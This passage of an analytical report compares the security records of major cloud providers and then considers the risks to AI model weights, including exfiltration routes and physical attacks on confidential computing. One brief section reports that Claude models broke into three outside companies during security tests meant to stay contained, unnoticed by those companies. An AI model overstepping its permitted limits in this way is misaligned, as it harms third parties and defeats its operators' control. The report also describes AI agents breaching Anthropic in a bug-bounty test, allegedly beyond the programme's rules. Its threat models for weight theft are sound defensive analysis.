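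The case of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who worked on the software for its AI data centres, was more serious. According to US prosecutors, he copied confidential files into the notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files, and uploaded them to a personal account. He did this for about a year from May 2022, while secretly working with two Chinese technology companies, one of which he had founded. The files described Google's AI chips and the systems that link thousands of them into a supercomputer. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

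Google's controls missed most of the copying as it happened. Prosecutors said that Google began to investigate after it detected more uploads in December 2023. It discovered the earlier ones the next month, after learning that Ding had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of his own company. BeyondCorp, which checks every request from Google's staff, was unlikely to stop an approved engineer on an approved laptop. The charges did not involve customers' data.

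Google also had cross-tenant flaws. In June 2025, the security company Tenable reported nine in Looker Studio, a tool that turns databases into charts and reports. They could have let attackers query victims' databases, according to The Hacker News (2026). Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Cross-Tenant SQL Injection Vulnerability on Big Query* (2025) describes one of them. Looker Studio could run a report with the credentials of whoever was viewing it. It filtered out forbidden database commands, but missed them if an attacker put an empty comment in front. Google fixed the nine flaws, and they became public in March 2026. There was no evidence that attackers had used them.

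Two other Google flaws from 2026 are harder to compare. SC Media's *Google Cloud Dialogflow CX vulnerability allowed AI agent hijacking* (2026) describes a flaw in a service for building chatbots. Someone allowed to edit one chatbot could take over the others in the same project and steal their chat logs, leaving almost no trace. The flaw did not let one customer attack another. Google's Application Integration, which connects companies' programs, also lacked a permission check, a flaw that OffSeq's *CVE-2026-12710* (2026) rates critical.

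### The four records side by side

| | AWS | Google | Microsoft | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed intrusions and insider thefts | Amazon Q code (2025) | Aurora (2009), cable tap (2013), Ding (2022–23), Salesforce (2025) | Russian intelligence (2020, 2023–24), Storm-0558 (2021, 2023) | Login servers and a healthcare hack (both 2025) |
| Customer data known stolen through the provider's failure | None | Details of Gmail accounts (2009), traffic between data centres (2013) | Government mail (2023), customers' emails to Microsoft (2023–24) | Login data (2025) |
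| Cross-tenant entries to August 2023 | 3 | 2 | 9 | Not counted |
| Widest known cross-tenant flaw | Glue: all its customers in a region | Looker Studio: databases connected to reports | Entra ID and Cosmos DB: almost every customer | AttachMe: many customers' disks |
| Time to fix | 2 days (build system) to 6 days (Glue) | Few exact dates | 1 day (API Management) to 101 days (SynLapse) | 1 day (AttachMe) |
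| Flaws in its cloud that attackers exploited | None known | None known | Token checks (2023), API Management (2026) | Probably old login software (2025) |
| Candour at its worst | Silent about Amazon Q until the press reported it | Left out the theft of its login code | Left a false account of the key theft uncorrected for six months | Denied a breach, then admitted one privately |

Fix times are less informative to customers than they seem. SynLapse needed a redesign, while the AWS examples are few and none needed much rebuilding. Tenable's *Microsoft Azure Data Explorer Cross-Tenant Data Leak with Custom Dashboard* describes a malicious dashboard that ran queries with the credentials of whoever opened it, much like a malicious report in Looker Studio. Microsoft confirmed the problem in 14 days and fixed it in 54. The precise date of Google's Looker Studio fix is not public, so customers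 cannot tell which company was faster, even though the two cases are similar.

### Why raw counts mislead

Relative to market share, Azure had roughly four times as many known cross-tenant flaws as AWS and about twice as many as Google. Synergy estimated that in mid-2023 AWS had about 32 percent of the market, Microsoft 22 percent and Google 11 percent. AWS ought to have the most known flaws, because a larger cloud attracts more attackers and researchers, and each of AWS's more than 200 services could have flaws.

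Chance could still explain part of the gap between Azure and AWS. If each of the 12 cross-tenant flaws found in the two had been equally likely to occur in either, Azure would have had nine or more about 7 percent of the time. Weighting by market share lowers that to about 2 percent. The uncertainty is larger than these figures suggest, because one team's success in finding flaws in a service can lead others to search similar services. The difference of one flaw between AWS and Google is too small to be meaningful.

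Researchers also look for flaws where they expect to find them and be paid. Microsoft and Google have paid for reports of cloud flaws for years, while AWS long accepted reports without paying for them. In November 2026 Google announced a top reward of $250,000 for a flaw in its cloud's design that gives full administrative control (Arghire, 2026, *Google Introduces $250,000 Root-in-Cloud Bug Bounty Reward*). If the reward works, Google's count of reported flaws will rise even as its cloud becomes safer.

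Researchers' skills also affect which clouds they study. Wiz's founders had worked on cloud security at Microsoft after selling their previous company to it, so Azure was a natural place for Wiz to begin. Many researchers also know Microsoft's login software from testing companies' office networks. Oracle's cloud is smaller and fewer outsiders study it, so its short list of known flaws is very weak evidence that it has few.

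### Which flaws get a public number

For most of the period the catalogue covers, providers rarely gave cloud flaws a CVE number, which is partly why its founders created it. The usual argument was that CVEs are for alerting customers to fixes they need to install, and customers have nothing to install when the provider repairs its own system. But without a number, customers and outside researchers have no reliable way to know that the flaw existed.

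In June 2024, less than three months after the Cyber Safety Review Board asked providers to list all their flaws, Microsoft said it would start publishing CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers did not need to act. Google made a similar promise in November 2024. AWS still assigns a CVE only when customers need to act, according to Act Security, so the Athena flaw has none. AWS does publish bulletins about some flaws it fixed without customers' help. Oracle does not appear to have made a comparable promise for its cloud.

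Counting CVEs would now make Microsoft and Google look worse because they disclose more. Microsoft has published 53 entries for cloud flaws that needed no customer action, and under AWS's rule it would have published none of them. Both companies' promises to disclose such flaws cover only critical ones, and each company decides which of its flaws are critical.

### Does it matter that Google owns Wiz?

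Some of the worst news about Microsoft's cloud came from Wiz, a company now owned by one of Microsoft's main competitors. Wiz found ChaosDB, ExtraReplica and CosmosEscape, and worked out how far the stolen Microsoft key could reach. Google agreed to buy Wiz for $32 billion in March 2025. When Wiz announced CosmosEscape in July 2026, Reuters described the company as "Alphabet-owned", after Google's parent company (*Cyber Firm Wiz Says Flaw Could Have Led to Mass Exposure*, Claims Journal, 2026).

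There is little reason to doubt the findings themselves. Wiz published most of its Azure work before the sale, and Microsoft fixed each flaw without disputing that it was real. Karl Fosaaen, a researcher at another security company, said of CosmosEscape, "It's not good," but added that such discoveries turn up periodically across cloud services. Wiz has also published flaws in AWS, Google Cloud and Oracle.

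The comparison also gives a fairly similar result without Wiz's findings. Of the nine critical Azure flaws that cirriustech names, Wiz found three: ChaosDB, ExtraReplica and OMIGOD, a flaw in software that Azure installed on customers' Linux machines. Removing them leaves six for Azure, three for AWS and none for Google. Palo Alto Networks found Azurescape, Orca found SynLapse, and the independent researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found the Entra ID flaw. The State Department noticed the forged tokens, and Equinor an attack through API Management.

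The sale of Wiz to Google is a bigger problem for judging Google's future record than its past one. When Wiz finds a flaw in Google Cloud, it now reports it to its own parent company, which can fix it quietly. Wiz may also spend more of its time on Google's rivals, which could make the overall picture unfair even if every finding were accurate. Wiz also hosts the catalogue, although outsiders can contribute to it and see every change. Future comparisons should give more weight to findings from firms such as Tenable, which has tested both Google and Microsoft.

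### Which differences hold up

Microsoft's record is arguably the worst of the three largest providers, even if the counts are set aside. The Entra ID flaw and CosmosEscape each endangered almost every customer of a central service. Spies used a stolen Microsoft key to read government mail, and other attackers exploited API Management. No public case at AWS or Google since 2013 combines a provider failure of that kind with the known theft of cloud customers' data.

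This is partly because Microsoft runs the mail and login systems of so many governments. Spies would attack any company in that position, and AWS and Google might have done no better under the same pressure. AWS also came close to a disaster with the JavaScript toolkit. But attention from spies does not explain why Microsoft left a key from 2016 in service, or why, five years after ChaosDB, it gave machines that ran customers' queries a key to every Cosmos DB account. Customers are also exposed to the attacks their provider attracts, whatever the reason.

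The evidence on AWS and Google is mixed, and does not show which of them an attacker would find easier to rob. AWS protected customers' memory from the L1TF attack and Google did not, but that was one test of one kind of flaw. Google has published more about how it protects its login keys, and has promised to issue CVEs that AWS does not. AWS has given the most specific public assurances about its searches of old logs.

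Oracle's handling of the 2025 theft is the clearest difference in candour, because the evidence is Oracle's own statements. Oracle told all its customers that there had been no breach, but privately admitted the breach to some of them. Microsoft's false account of the theft of its key was also serious, but Microsoft had itself announced the intrusion and eventually corrected the account publicly.

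## What "no evidence of exploitation" shows, and how self-run systems compare

Oracle denied a breach that had happened, but a true statement can also give customers false comfort. When providers announce a flaw in their cloud, they usually add that they found no evidence of exploitation. That is reassuring if the provider kept good records and searched them well, but a provider that kept no records could truthfully say the same thing.

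### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that attackers exploit one in ten serious cloud flaws before the provider fixes them, and that the provider's search would uncover half of those attacks. Out of 1,000 flaws, attackers would exploit 100, and the provider would uncover the attacks on 50 of them. It would report "no evidence" for the other 50 and for the 900 flaws that nobody exploited. Attackers would have exploited 50 of the 950 flaws with a "no evidence" report, or 5.3 percent.

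More generally, let p be the chance that someone exploited the flaw, before anyone looks at the logs, and d the chance that the search would have uncovered it. If the search finds nothing, the remaining chance of exploitation is:

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

| Chance of exploitation before the search (p) | After a clean search, d = 0% | d = 50% | d = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
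| 10% | 10% | 5.3% | 1.1% |
| 30% | 30% | 17.6% | 4.1% |

Nobody knows the value of p. No attacker is publicly known to have used ChaosDB, SynLapse or the Entra ID flaw before researchers reported them, which suggests p is fairly low. But that evidence comes largely from the providers' own searches, so its strength depends on d.

The remaining doubts also add up. If a provider has ten such flaws over the years, with p at 10 percent and d at 50 percent, the chance that attackers secretly exploited at least one is about 42 percent. With d at 90 percent it is about 10 percent. (This treats the ten cases as independent.)

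### What makes a search worth trusting

Short log retention lowers d sharply. Suppose a flaw existed for two years, an attack was equally likely at any time, and a search would find 90 percent of attacks in the period the logs cover. If the provider has logs for the full two years, d is 90 percent. If it has only the last three months, d is about 11 percent, and a search that finds nothing lowers a 10 percent probability of an attack only to 9 percent. This is why AWS's statement about Glue, based on logs going back to the service's launch, was much stronger evidence than the usual "no evidence of exploitation".

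Keeping logs for a long time doesn't help if the attack leaves no trace in them. Reading data through the Entra ID flaw left nothing in customers' logs, and requests made with a stolen Cosmos DB key looked much like requests from the customer's own application. For attacks like these, d could be close to zero unless the provider has other records.

Searching for signs of an attack can work much better than routine monitoring once someone has explained the attack. Microsoft overlooked the forged tokens in 2023 for at least a month, but after identifying the stolen key, it could pick out the forgeries with high confidence. The Cyber Safety Review Board reports that Microsoft also obtained the program the spies used to sign their tokens, which helped it focus its search of the logs. A provider that failed to notice an attack may therefore still be right about how far the attack went, at least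 for the period its logs cover.

AWS said the only related activity it found in Glue was the researchers' own, and Microsoft said the same of Synapse. Finding the researchers' attack is better than finding nothing, because it shows that the logs recorded this kind of attack. But it is an imperfect test of the search, because the providers already knew roughly when and where to look.

"No evidence of exploitation" can also be strong evidence about one kind of harm and weak evidence about another. After the API Management attack, Equinor could be sure that its gas was still flowing, but it was harder to know whether anyone had copied its data.

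### Who noticed first

Past incidents give some idea of how well providers notice attacks. The table leaves out attacks, such as the Capital One theft, that relied on customers' own mistakes.

| Incident | Who noticed first | How long it had gone on |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora (2009) | Google | At least a year, according to US officials |
| RSA (2011) | RSA | Days |
| DigiNotar (2011) | DigiNotar, but a Gmail user found the forged Google certificate | A month; seven weeks for the Google certificate |
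| Tap on Google's cables (2013) | An outsider, through Snowden's leak | Unknown |
| SolarWinds (2020) | A customer, FireEye | Six to nine months |
| Theft of Google's AI chip secrets (2022–23) | Google | About 19 months |
| Stolen Microsoft key (2023) | A customer, the State Department | At least a month |
| Russian theft of Microsoft's mail (2023–24) | Microsoft | Six or seven weeks |
| Oracle's login servers (2025) | Oracle, reportedly | A month or more |
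| Amazon Q (2025) | Unclear | Unclear |
| API Management (2026) | A customer, Equinor | Unknown |
| ChaosDB, SynLapse, Glue, Entra ID, CosmosEscape and similar flaws | Outside researchers | No known attack |

Providers, counting RSA and DigiNotar, were the first to notice six of these attacks, all on their own offices, staff files or servers. But in both known attacks through flaws in Microsoft's cloud, a customer noticed first. A plausible reason is that a provider knows how its own employees normally behave, while an intruder with a forged token or stolen password looks like one of millions of customers. The customer is better placed to notice something odd, if it has the logs and someone to read them.

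The table is a biased sample, however. A provider that catches an intruder early may never announce it, but it can hardly keep an attack secret once a government department or an energy company has found it, so the table makes providers look worse at detection than they are. It also omits attacks that nobody noticed, which makes everyone look better. The last row is very weak evidence of whether providers find their own flaws, because researchers publish what they find and providers often don't.

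So the table cannot give a value for d, but it is a good reason not to assume the provider would have noticed an attack on its customers while it was happening.

### The 2021 attacks on Exchange servers

A cloud provider's poor record matters less if the alternative is worse. The main alternative is for customers to run their own systems. Microsoft's email software allows a fairly direct comparison because customers can either rent it as Exchange Online or run Exchange Server on their own machines.

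In early 2021 attackers exploited several previously unknown flaws in Exchange Server. Exchange Online was not vulnerable. The attacks multiplied over two weeks from late February, according to Fortune (2021), and Microsoft released fixes on March 2. The US government later blamed China for the campaign. Microsoft (2021) said the campaign began as a state operation but criminals soon joined in, some using ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. SecurityWeek reported that the security company ESET had seen more than ten groups attacking the servers.

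Customers had to install the fixes themselves. Of about 400,000 servers, more than 82,000 still needed the update on March 12. Around 30,000 remained vulnerable three weeks after the disclosure, according to The Record's *Microsoft*. That was a fast response for so many separate organisations, but the attackers moved faster. ZDNet's *Everything you need to know about the Microsoft Exchange Server hack* cites estimates of at least 30,000 hacked organisations in the United States, and perhaps 60,000. Updating late also did not remove intruders who were already inside.

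Two years later, the spies with Microsoft's stolen key entered the mailboxes of 22 organisations on Exchange Online, along with about 500 personal accounts. Far more victims were on self-run servers. But this comparison makes the cloud look somewhat safer than it was, because the key could have opened almost any mailbox there. Outsiders can also count vulnerable self-run servers more easily, because anyone can scan the internet for machines that lack an update, while nobody outside Microsoft can scan its identity system.

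### The 2025 attacks on SharePoint servers

Much the same thing happened in July 2025 with SharePoint, Microsoft's software for storing and sharing documents. Attackers exploited flaws in the version that customers run themselves, after an earlier Microsoft fix proved incomplete. The Dutch security firm Eye Security scanned the internet and found about 400 compromised servers. Microsoft said the cloud version was not affected. The US Department of Energy, one of the victims, said the damage was minimal partly because it kept so much of its work in Microsoft's cloud.

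The attackers also copied the secret keys that SharePoint servers use to check whether data sent to them is genuine. With a copied key, they could get back into a server even after its owner installed the fix, so owners had to replace the keys too. Keys can still be stolen from privately run servers, but each key stolen in this attack opened only its owner's systems.

Both cases also show that "self-run" is a matter of degree. The customers owned the machines but ran flawed software written by Microsoft, so tens of thousands of them were exposed at the same time.

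### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic

The Exchange victims included many small organisations that could not afford a security team. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, has the money for a very good one, but in October 2026 the security startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. Cathedral, which four former staff members of the US government's cost-cutting body DOGE had founded a few months earlier, ran the test under a programme in which Anthropic invites outsiders to look for weaknesses.

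The agents got in through flaws in software that Anthropic had bought from other companies for sales and administration. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that they reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Cathedral called this a warning to American companies that weaknesses in ordinary office software can endanger even the most advanced organisations.

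Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, but said it had not reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. Anthropic also said Cathedral had first spent days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. The 12 hours may therefore cover only the route that worked. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the risk to national security, breaking some of the programme's rules and not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to an absolute minimum.

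Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, read Cathedral's report at the Washington Post's request. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem that is common and hard to solve, but that Anthropic could have handled it better, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Post's story. His assessment seems fair, and it is the only one from someone outside the two companies who had read the report.

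Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged "some of Cathedral's activity" before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes the company as saying it had "no evidence" that anyone else had exploited the flaws. The monitoring caught part of a real intrusion, which gives the public a rare hint of what d might be. It would probably have had a fair chance of catching another intrusion, but could have missed it.

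Many organisations would have done worse. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three outside companies during security tests that were supposed to stay contained. According to The Deep View, none of the companies had detected the break-ins. Anthropic found them by reviewing more than 141,000 records of its own tests. Any of the three companies could have honestly told a customer that it had no evidence of a breach.

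### Expected loss and worst-case loss

The usual argument for the cloud is that a hyperscaler defends its systems better than nearly all of its customers could, because it employs thousands of specialists and can repair a flaw for everyone at once. Microsoft closed the API Management flaw within a day of discovering it, while a fifth of Exchange servers still lacked their update after ten days. The usual reply is that a provider's failure can expose all its customers together. The Cyber Safety Review Board warned that an attacker who compromises a provider can quickly move on to its customers.

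Both arguments can be right, because they concern different kinds of loss. Suppose 1,000 companies each hold data worth $1 million. If they run their own systems, each has a 5 percent chance of losing its data in any year, independently of the others. If they all use one provider, that provider has a 1 percent chance each year of a failure that exposes all of them.

| | Each runs its own system | All use one provider |
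|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per company per year | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| Typical year | 30 to 70 companies lose their data | None does |
| Worst plausible year | About 70 companies, $70 million | All 1,000 companies, $1 billion |

The expected loss, or the average over many years, is five times lower with the provider, but the worst-case loss is about 14 times higher. An individual company can lose only its own $1 million either way, so the provider is the better choice for it. Concentrated risk is mainly a problem for whoever bears the combined loss, such as an insurer or a government that keeps all its departments' mail in one place.

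The two columns differ less in real attacks. The Exchange attacks showed that self-run systems do not fail independently, and attackers who break into a provider rarely take everything. Most Exchange Online customers were safe in 2023 because the spies had no interest in them.

The owner of something extremely valuable doesn't have that protection. It would be among the first targets after a break-in at the provider, so its risk is higher than the average customer's. Self-hosting also makes more sense for such an owner, if it can defend itself better than the provider would. In the example, it would have to get its own risk below 1 percent a year, compared with 5 percent for the average company. A few governments and companies might achieve that by keeping a small system off the internet and letting very few people near it. Most would probably overestimate their own security, particularly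 if they have never noticed a break-in.

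## What the record means for AI model weights

The weights of a leading AI model are among the most valuable files a cloud provider can hold. A thief who copies them and has enough computers can run the model without paying to train it and without the developer's filters and monitoring. No theft of a leading developer's weights from one of the largest cloud providers has become public, so anyone judging the risk has to reason from how these providers have failed to protect other assets.

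### Who holds the weights

In February 2026 Anthropic offered its main Claude models directly and through AWS's Bedrock, Google's Vertex and Microsoft's Azure, according to its risk report from that month. A version for US national security work ran in AWS's Secret and Top Secret clouds. The three largest cloud providers therefore probably all hold copies of the weights, although a provider can also sell access to a model that runs elsewhere. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Habryka (2025) infers that the copies sit in many ordinary data centres, because customers can use Claude in many regions.

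Anthropic has trained its models on machines rented from AWS and Google. OpenAI has announced large computing contracts with Microsoft, Oracle and AWS, though a contract does not show where a particular model's weights are stored. Google trains and serves its Gemini models in its own data centres, so it both owns the weights and stores them.

Developers also rent from neoclouds, smaller providers that specialise in AI chips. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) reports that the leading developers rent bare metal from neoclouds (whole computers without the provider's hypervisor) and generally limit the operator to read-only access. Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt tested 32 clusters at 25 providers for the research firm SemiAnalysis. In some clusters, one tenant could read other tenants' data, and in one, a tenant could run code on another's machines. Some providers had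 still not fixed an NVIDIA Container Toolkit flaw from 2025.

### How weights differ from mail and databases

A company can replace a stolen signing key, but a developer cannot revoke stolen weights. Even if the developer trains a better model, the thief keeps a working copy of the old one, which loses value only as newer models overtake it. The developer therefore has to detect the theft while the weights are being copied. When the State Department noticed spies in its email, it could still protect the messages they had not read, but a developer that discovers the theft a day after the copying is finished has little left to protect.

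Restricting who may use a model does not make its weights safer. Anthropic limits its Mythos 5 model to invited users because of the model's hacking skills. But the more widely available Fable 5 has identical weights and broader filters, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's summary of the company's document. Anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore also have those of Mythos 5.

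The defender's main advantage is that weights are large. Anthropic's weights take up several terabytes, and the company limits how fast data can leave its sensitive systems. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, an attacker could copy a two-terabyte model in under half an hour. With a limit of one megabyte per second, it would take 23 days, which gives someone watching the traffic a fair chance to notice.

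Such limits are harder to set on a system that sends out answers all day. A popular service might produce 500 billion words a day, or about three terabytes of text, so a limit high enough for the whole service would also let a thief send out a copy of the weights. The limit has to apply to each machine or small group of machines. A thief can also shrink the weights before sending them by storing each number less precisely, often with only a small loss of quality. A limit on network traffic does not stop someone who controls the network or can carry a disk out of the building.

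Encryption can protect weights in storage and on the cables between data centres. But the processor has to calculate with the unencrypted weights, so on an ordinary server they are readable in memory for as long as the model runs, which for a popular model is around the clock.

### Where each kind of failure could lead

The risk depends partly on how the developer uses the cloud. In a dedicated training cluster, one developer rents entire machines. On a shared serving platform, such as Bedrock, the provider offers several developers' models to its own customers. The entries in the table are inferences from past incidents involving other assets, not records of attacks on weights.

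| Failure | Dedicated training cluster | Shared serving platform |
|---|---|---|
| Forged identity | A false administrator could open stored weights | A false customer could only use the model; a false operator might reach the weights |
| Control-plane takeover | Could attach disks, start machines and lift network limits | Could expose many developers' models at once |
| Managed-service flaw | Little directly, but could leak passwords that lead to the cluster | Could expose weights, because the platform is itself a managed service |
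| Virtual machine escape | Little, because no other tenant shares the machines | Serious if customers' code runs on the same computers as the weights |
| Corporate intrusion | Could reveal designs and logins | The same, and the provider's engineers may have more access |

An attacker with a forged identity might be able to get model weights without touching the training cluster. Long training runs regularly save checkpoints, which are complete copies of the weights so far, so that a crash does not waste weeks of work. Someone who became an administrator of the developer's tenant, as the Entra ID flaw would have allowed, could look for the latest checkpoint in storage. Anthropic requires a second employee to approve access to weights, and rejects sensitive operations from outside approved network locations. Those rules should stop an outsider with one stolen login, but they would help less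 against someone who could also forge the second employee's approval or change the rules.

Dedicated machines give little protection against a takeover of the control plane, which still manages them. Anthropic uses the cloud's own policy controls to stop anyone from writing weights to storage outside its security perimeter. An attacker who controls the control plane might turn off these policies, much as the ChaosDB researchers deleted the firewall rules that confined them.

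A shared platform for serving models resembles the managed services that failed between 2021 and 2026. A prompt is less dangerous than a database query because it is only text for the model to process. Features that run customers' code or accept their files near the weights are more dangerous, since ChaosDB, SynLapse and CosmosEscape all began with features of this kind.

An attacker could steal much more data through some virtual machine escapes than through others. The 2025 processor leak on Google Cloud copied one byte a second, so copying two terabytes would take more than 60,000 years. But it did copy a website's private key, and a key to the storage that holds the weights would be just as small.

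A spy in a provider's office network probably would not find weights there, so the spy would look for documents and logins that lead to them, much as the Chinese group seems to have done at Microsoft in 2021. An insider may already have the logins, as Linwei Ding did when he copied Google's AI chip secrets.

Attackers have more ways into a shared platform than into a training cluster, because strangers use the platform and the provider runs it. But the training cluster may hold a model that is months ahead of anything on sale. A developer that worries most about its newest model should therefore examine the provider's control plane and identity system most closely, which are also where Microsoft's worst failures occurred.

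### What developers promise

In 2024 the research organisation RAND proposed five security levels for model weights, SL1 to SL5. SL3 should stop criminal groups and many insiders. SL4 should stop routine operations by the most capable state agencies, and SL5 should stop even those agencies' top-priority operations. RAND thought SL5 was not yet achievable.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still used RAND's scale in July. It recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly at SL4 for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, or that could automate AI research. Anthropic says it cannot commit to this on its own. For models that could automate AI research, its own plan includes ambitious research projects on how to stop the best-resourced attackers.

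Anthropic's current protections, called ASL-3, are meant only to stop most criminals, activists and corporate spies from stealing weights. They do not cover states that specifically target the company, or "sophisticated insiders", whom Anthropic defines as insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process weights. According to the blog's summary of the August report, no leading AI developer can yet stop such attackers, and the problem is growing as Anthropic adds computing providers whose security is uneven.

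This is candid, but it leaves out the kind of attacker behind the worst known break-ins at Google and Microsoft. Anthropic lists ten controls on its weights, such as hourly logins for privileged accounts, but in August it redacted the caveats to six of them without saying which six. Hiding weaknesses from attackers is reasonable, but it also prevents outsiders from knowing which controls to rely on.

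Other developers have made promises too. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counts twelve companies with published safety policies and lists weight security as a common element. The twelve include Amazon, Microsoft and Google (through Google DeepMind), which build their own models and also rent computers to rivals.

### Are the provider's own staff covered?

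Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued in November 2025 that Anthropic's use of outside cloud providers violated its own policy commitment to withstand corporate espionage teams. He wrote that if a senior executive at Amazon, Google or Microsoft ordered a theft, that company's staff could walk up to a machine running Claude, alter the access records and copy the weights from its memory.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, replied that the company extended ASL-3 protections to all its cloud environments. Habryka then asked whether that covered a theft backed by an executive, and reports that Clinton pointed to a change in the policy. Until May 2025, the policy had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from its scope, but that month's revision excluded all sophisticated insiders (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky also said the scenario was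 out of scope, and doubted that these companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners.

Anthropic was therefore counting some of its providers' staff as insiders. Habryka objected that almost everyone else takes "insiders" to mean a company's own employees, and estimated that Anthropic's reading could exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people. Karnofsky thought far fewer people at the providers had authorised access to weights. He added that he had associated "insiders" with access to the weights themselves, and did not know why the policy referred to the systems that process them. Anthropic used the same wording in February 2026, and its definition still did not mention providers' employees.

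Habryka has the stronger argument about the wording, but the theft he describes is unlikely. He estimated a chance of about 6 percent that any of the three companies would think it worth the risk within a year. Max Hodak, a technology entrepreneur, replied that if Microsoft were caught, it would lose far more than it could have gained and its executives would go to prison. A more realistic danger is a single employee who, without orders from the company, steals the weights for a foreign state or to sell them. If that employee has access to the systems that run the model, Anthropic's commitment does not cover that theft either.

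Even the recommendations of July 2026 might not settle this. Under them, a developer would protect its weights against malicious insiders with the most access, up to its own chief executive. But companies bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their weights. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft joined such a regime, a developer could follow the recommendations and still trust its hosts completely.

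### Keeping the keys away from the provider

A developer can depend less on its host by holding the encryption keys itself. Anthropic began offering business customers a similar option in September 2026, letting them use their own cloud storage and keys for the activity logs that Anthropic uses to detect misuse, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. The same approach protects stored copies of weights, including checkpoints, from someone who takes over the storage service. But the machine that runs the model needs the key, so whoever controls that machine can take the key or the weights.

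Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. The processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with a key that stays inside the chip, so the provider's hypervisor and administrators cannot read it. The weights get there in four steps:

1. The developer stores the weights in the cloud in encrypted form and keeps the key in a system of its own.
2. When the protected virtual machine starts, the chip takes a fingerprint of the software and signs it with a secret key. This is called attestation.
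3. The developer's system checks the signature and the fingerprint, and sends the key to the weights only if both are right.
4. The virtual machine decrypts the weights inside its protected memory. Some recent GPUs can protect their own memory in a similar way.

An attacker who took over the control plane or escaped from a neighbouring virtual machine should then find only encrypted data. A flaw in the software that runs the model could still expose the weights, because that software has to read them. The developer also has to trust the chip's maker. Anthropic has published a paper on how to run models this way, but Habryka wrote in 2025 that most of its measures were not standard practice in data centres.

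Physical attacks published in the autumn of 2025 showed that the protection is much weaker against someone who can open the server. In Battering RAM, researchers from KU Leuven and two British universities put a circuit board costing about $50 between a processor and its memory. The board behaved normally while the computer started, then redirected requests for protected memory. This let the team read data that Intel's chips were supposed to protect and defeat attestation on AMD's chips.

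TEE.fail, by a team that included researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, worked on newer memory with equipment costing less than $1,000. The processors always encrypted the same data at the same address in the same way. The team recorded the encrypted traffic, looked for repeats, and recovered secret keys used for attestation. A thief with such a key can make an ordinary computer pass as a protected one, so the developer's system will send it the key to the weights. The team showed that the same attack could undermine NVIDIA's protection for GPUs.

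Intel and AMD said their products were not designed to stop physical attacks. A remote hacker could not use these methods without help inside the building, so confidential computing is still worth having against most of the failures in the table. But the host's technicians can open the servers, and they are among the people a developer would most like to avoid trusting. A developer can refuse attestations from chips it does not recognise, but it still needs cameras, locks and accurate access records, which the host normally provides.

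Anthropic added goals for physical security to its plans in October 2026, as it built more data centres of its own and used more bare-metal machines. In its own buildings it can choose who gets near the servers, but it has to control that access at least as well as the hyperscalers, which have been doing it for much longer.
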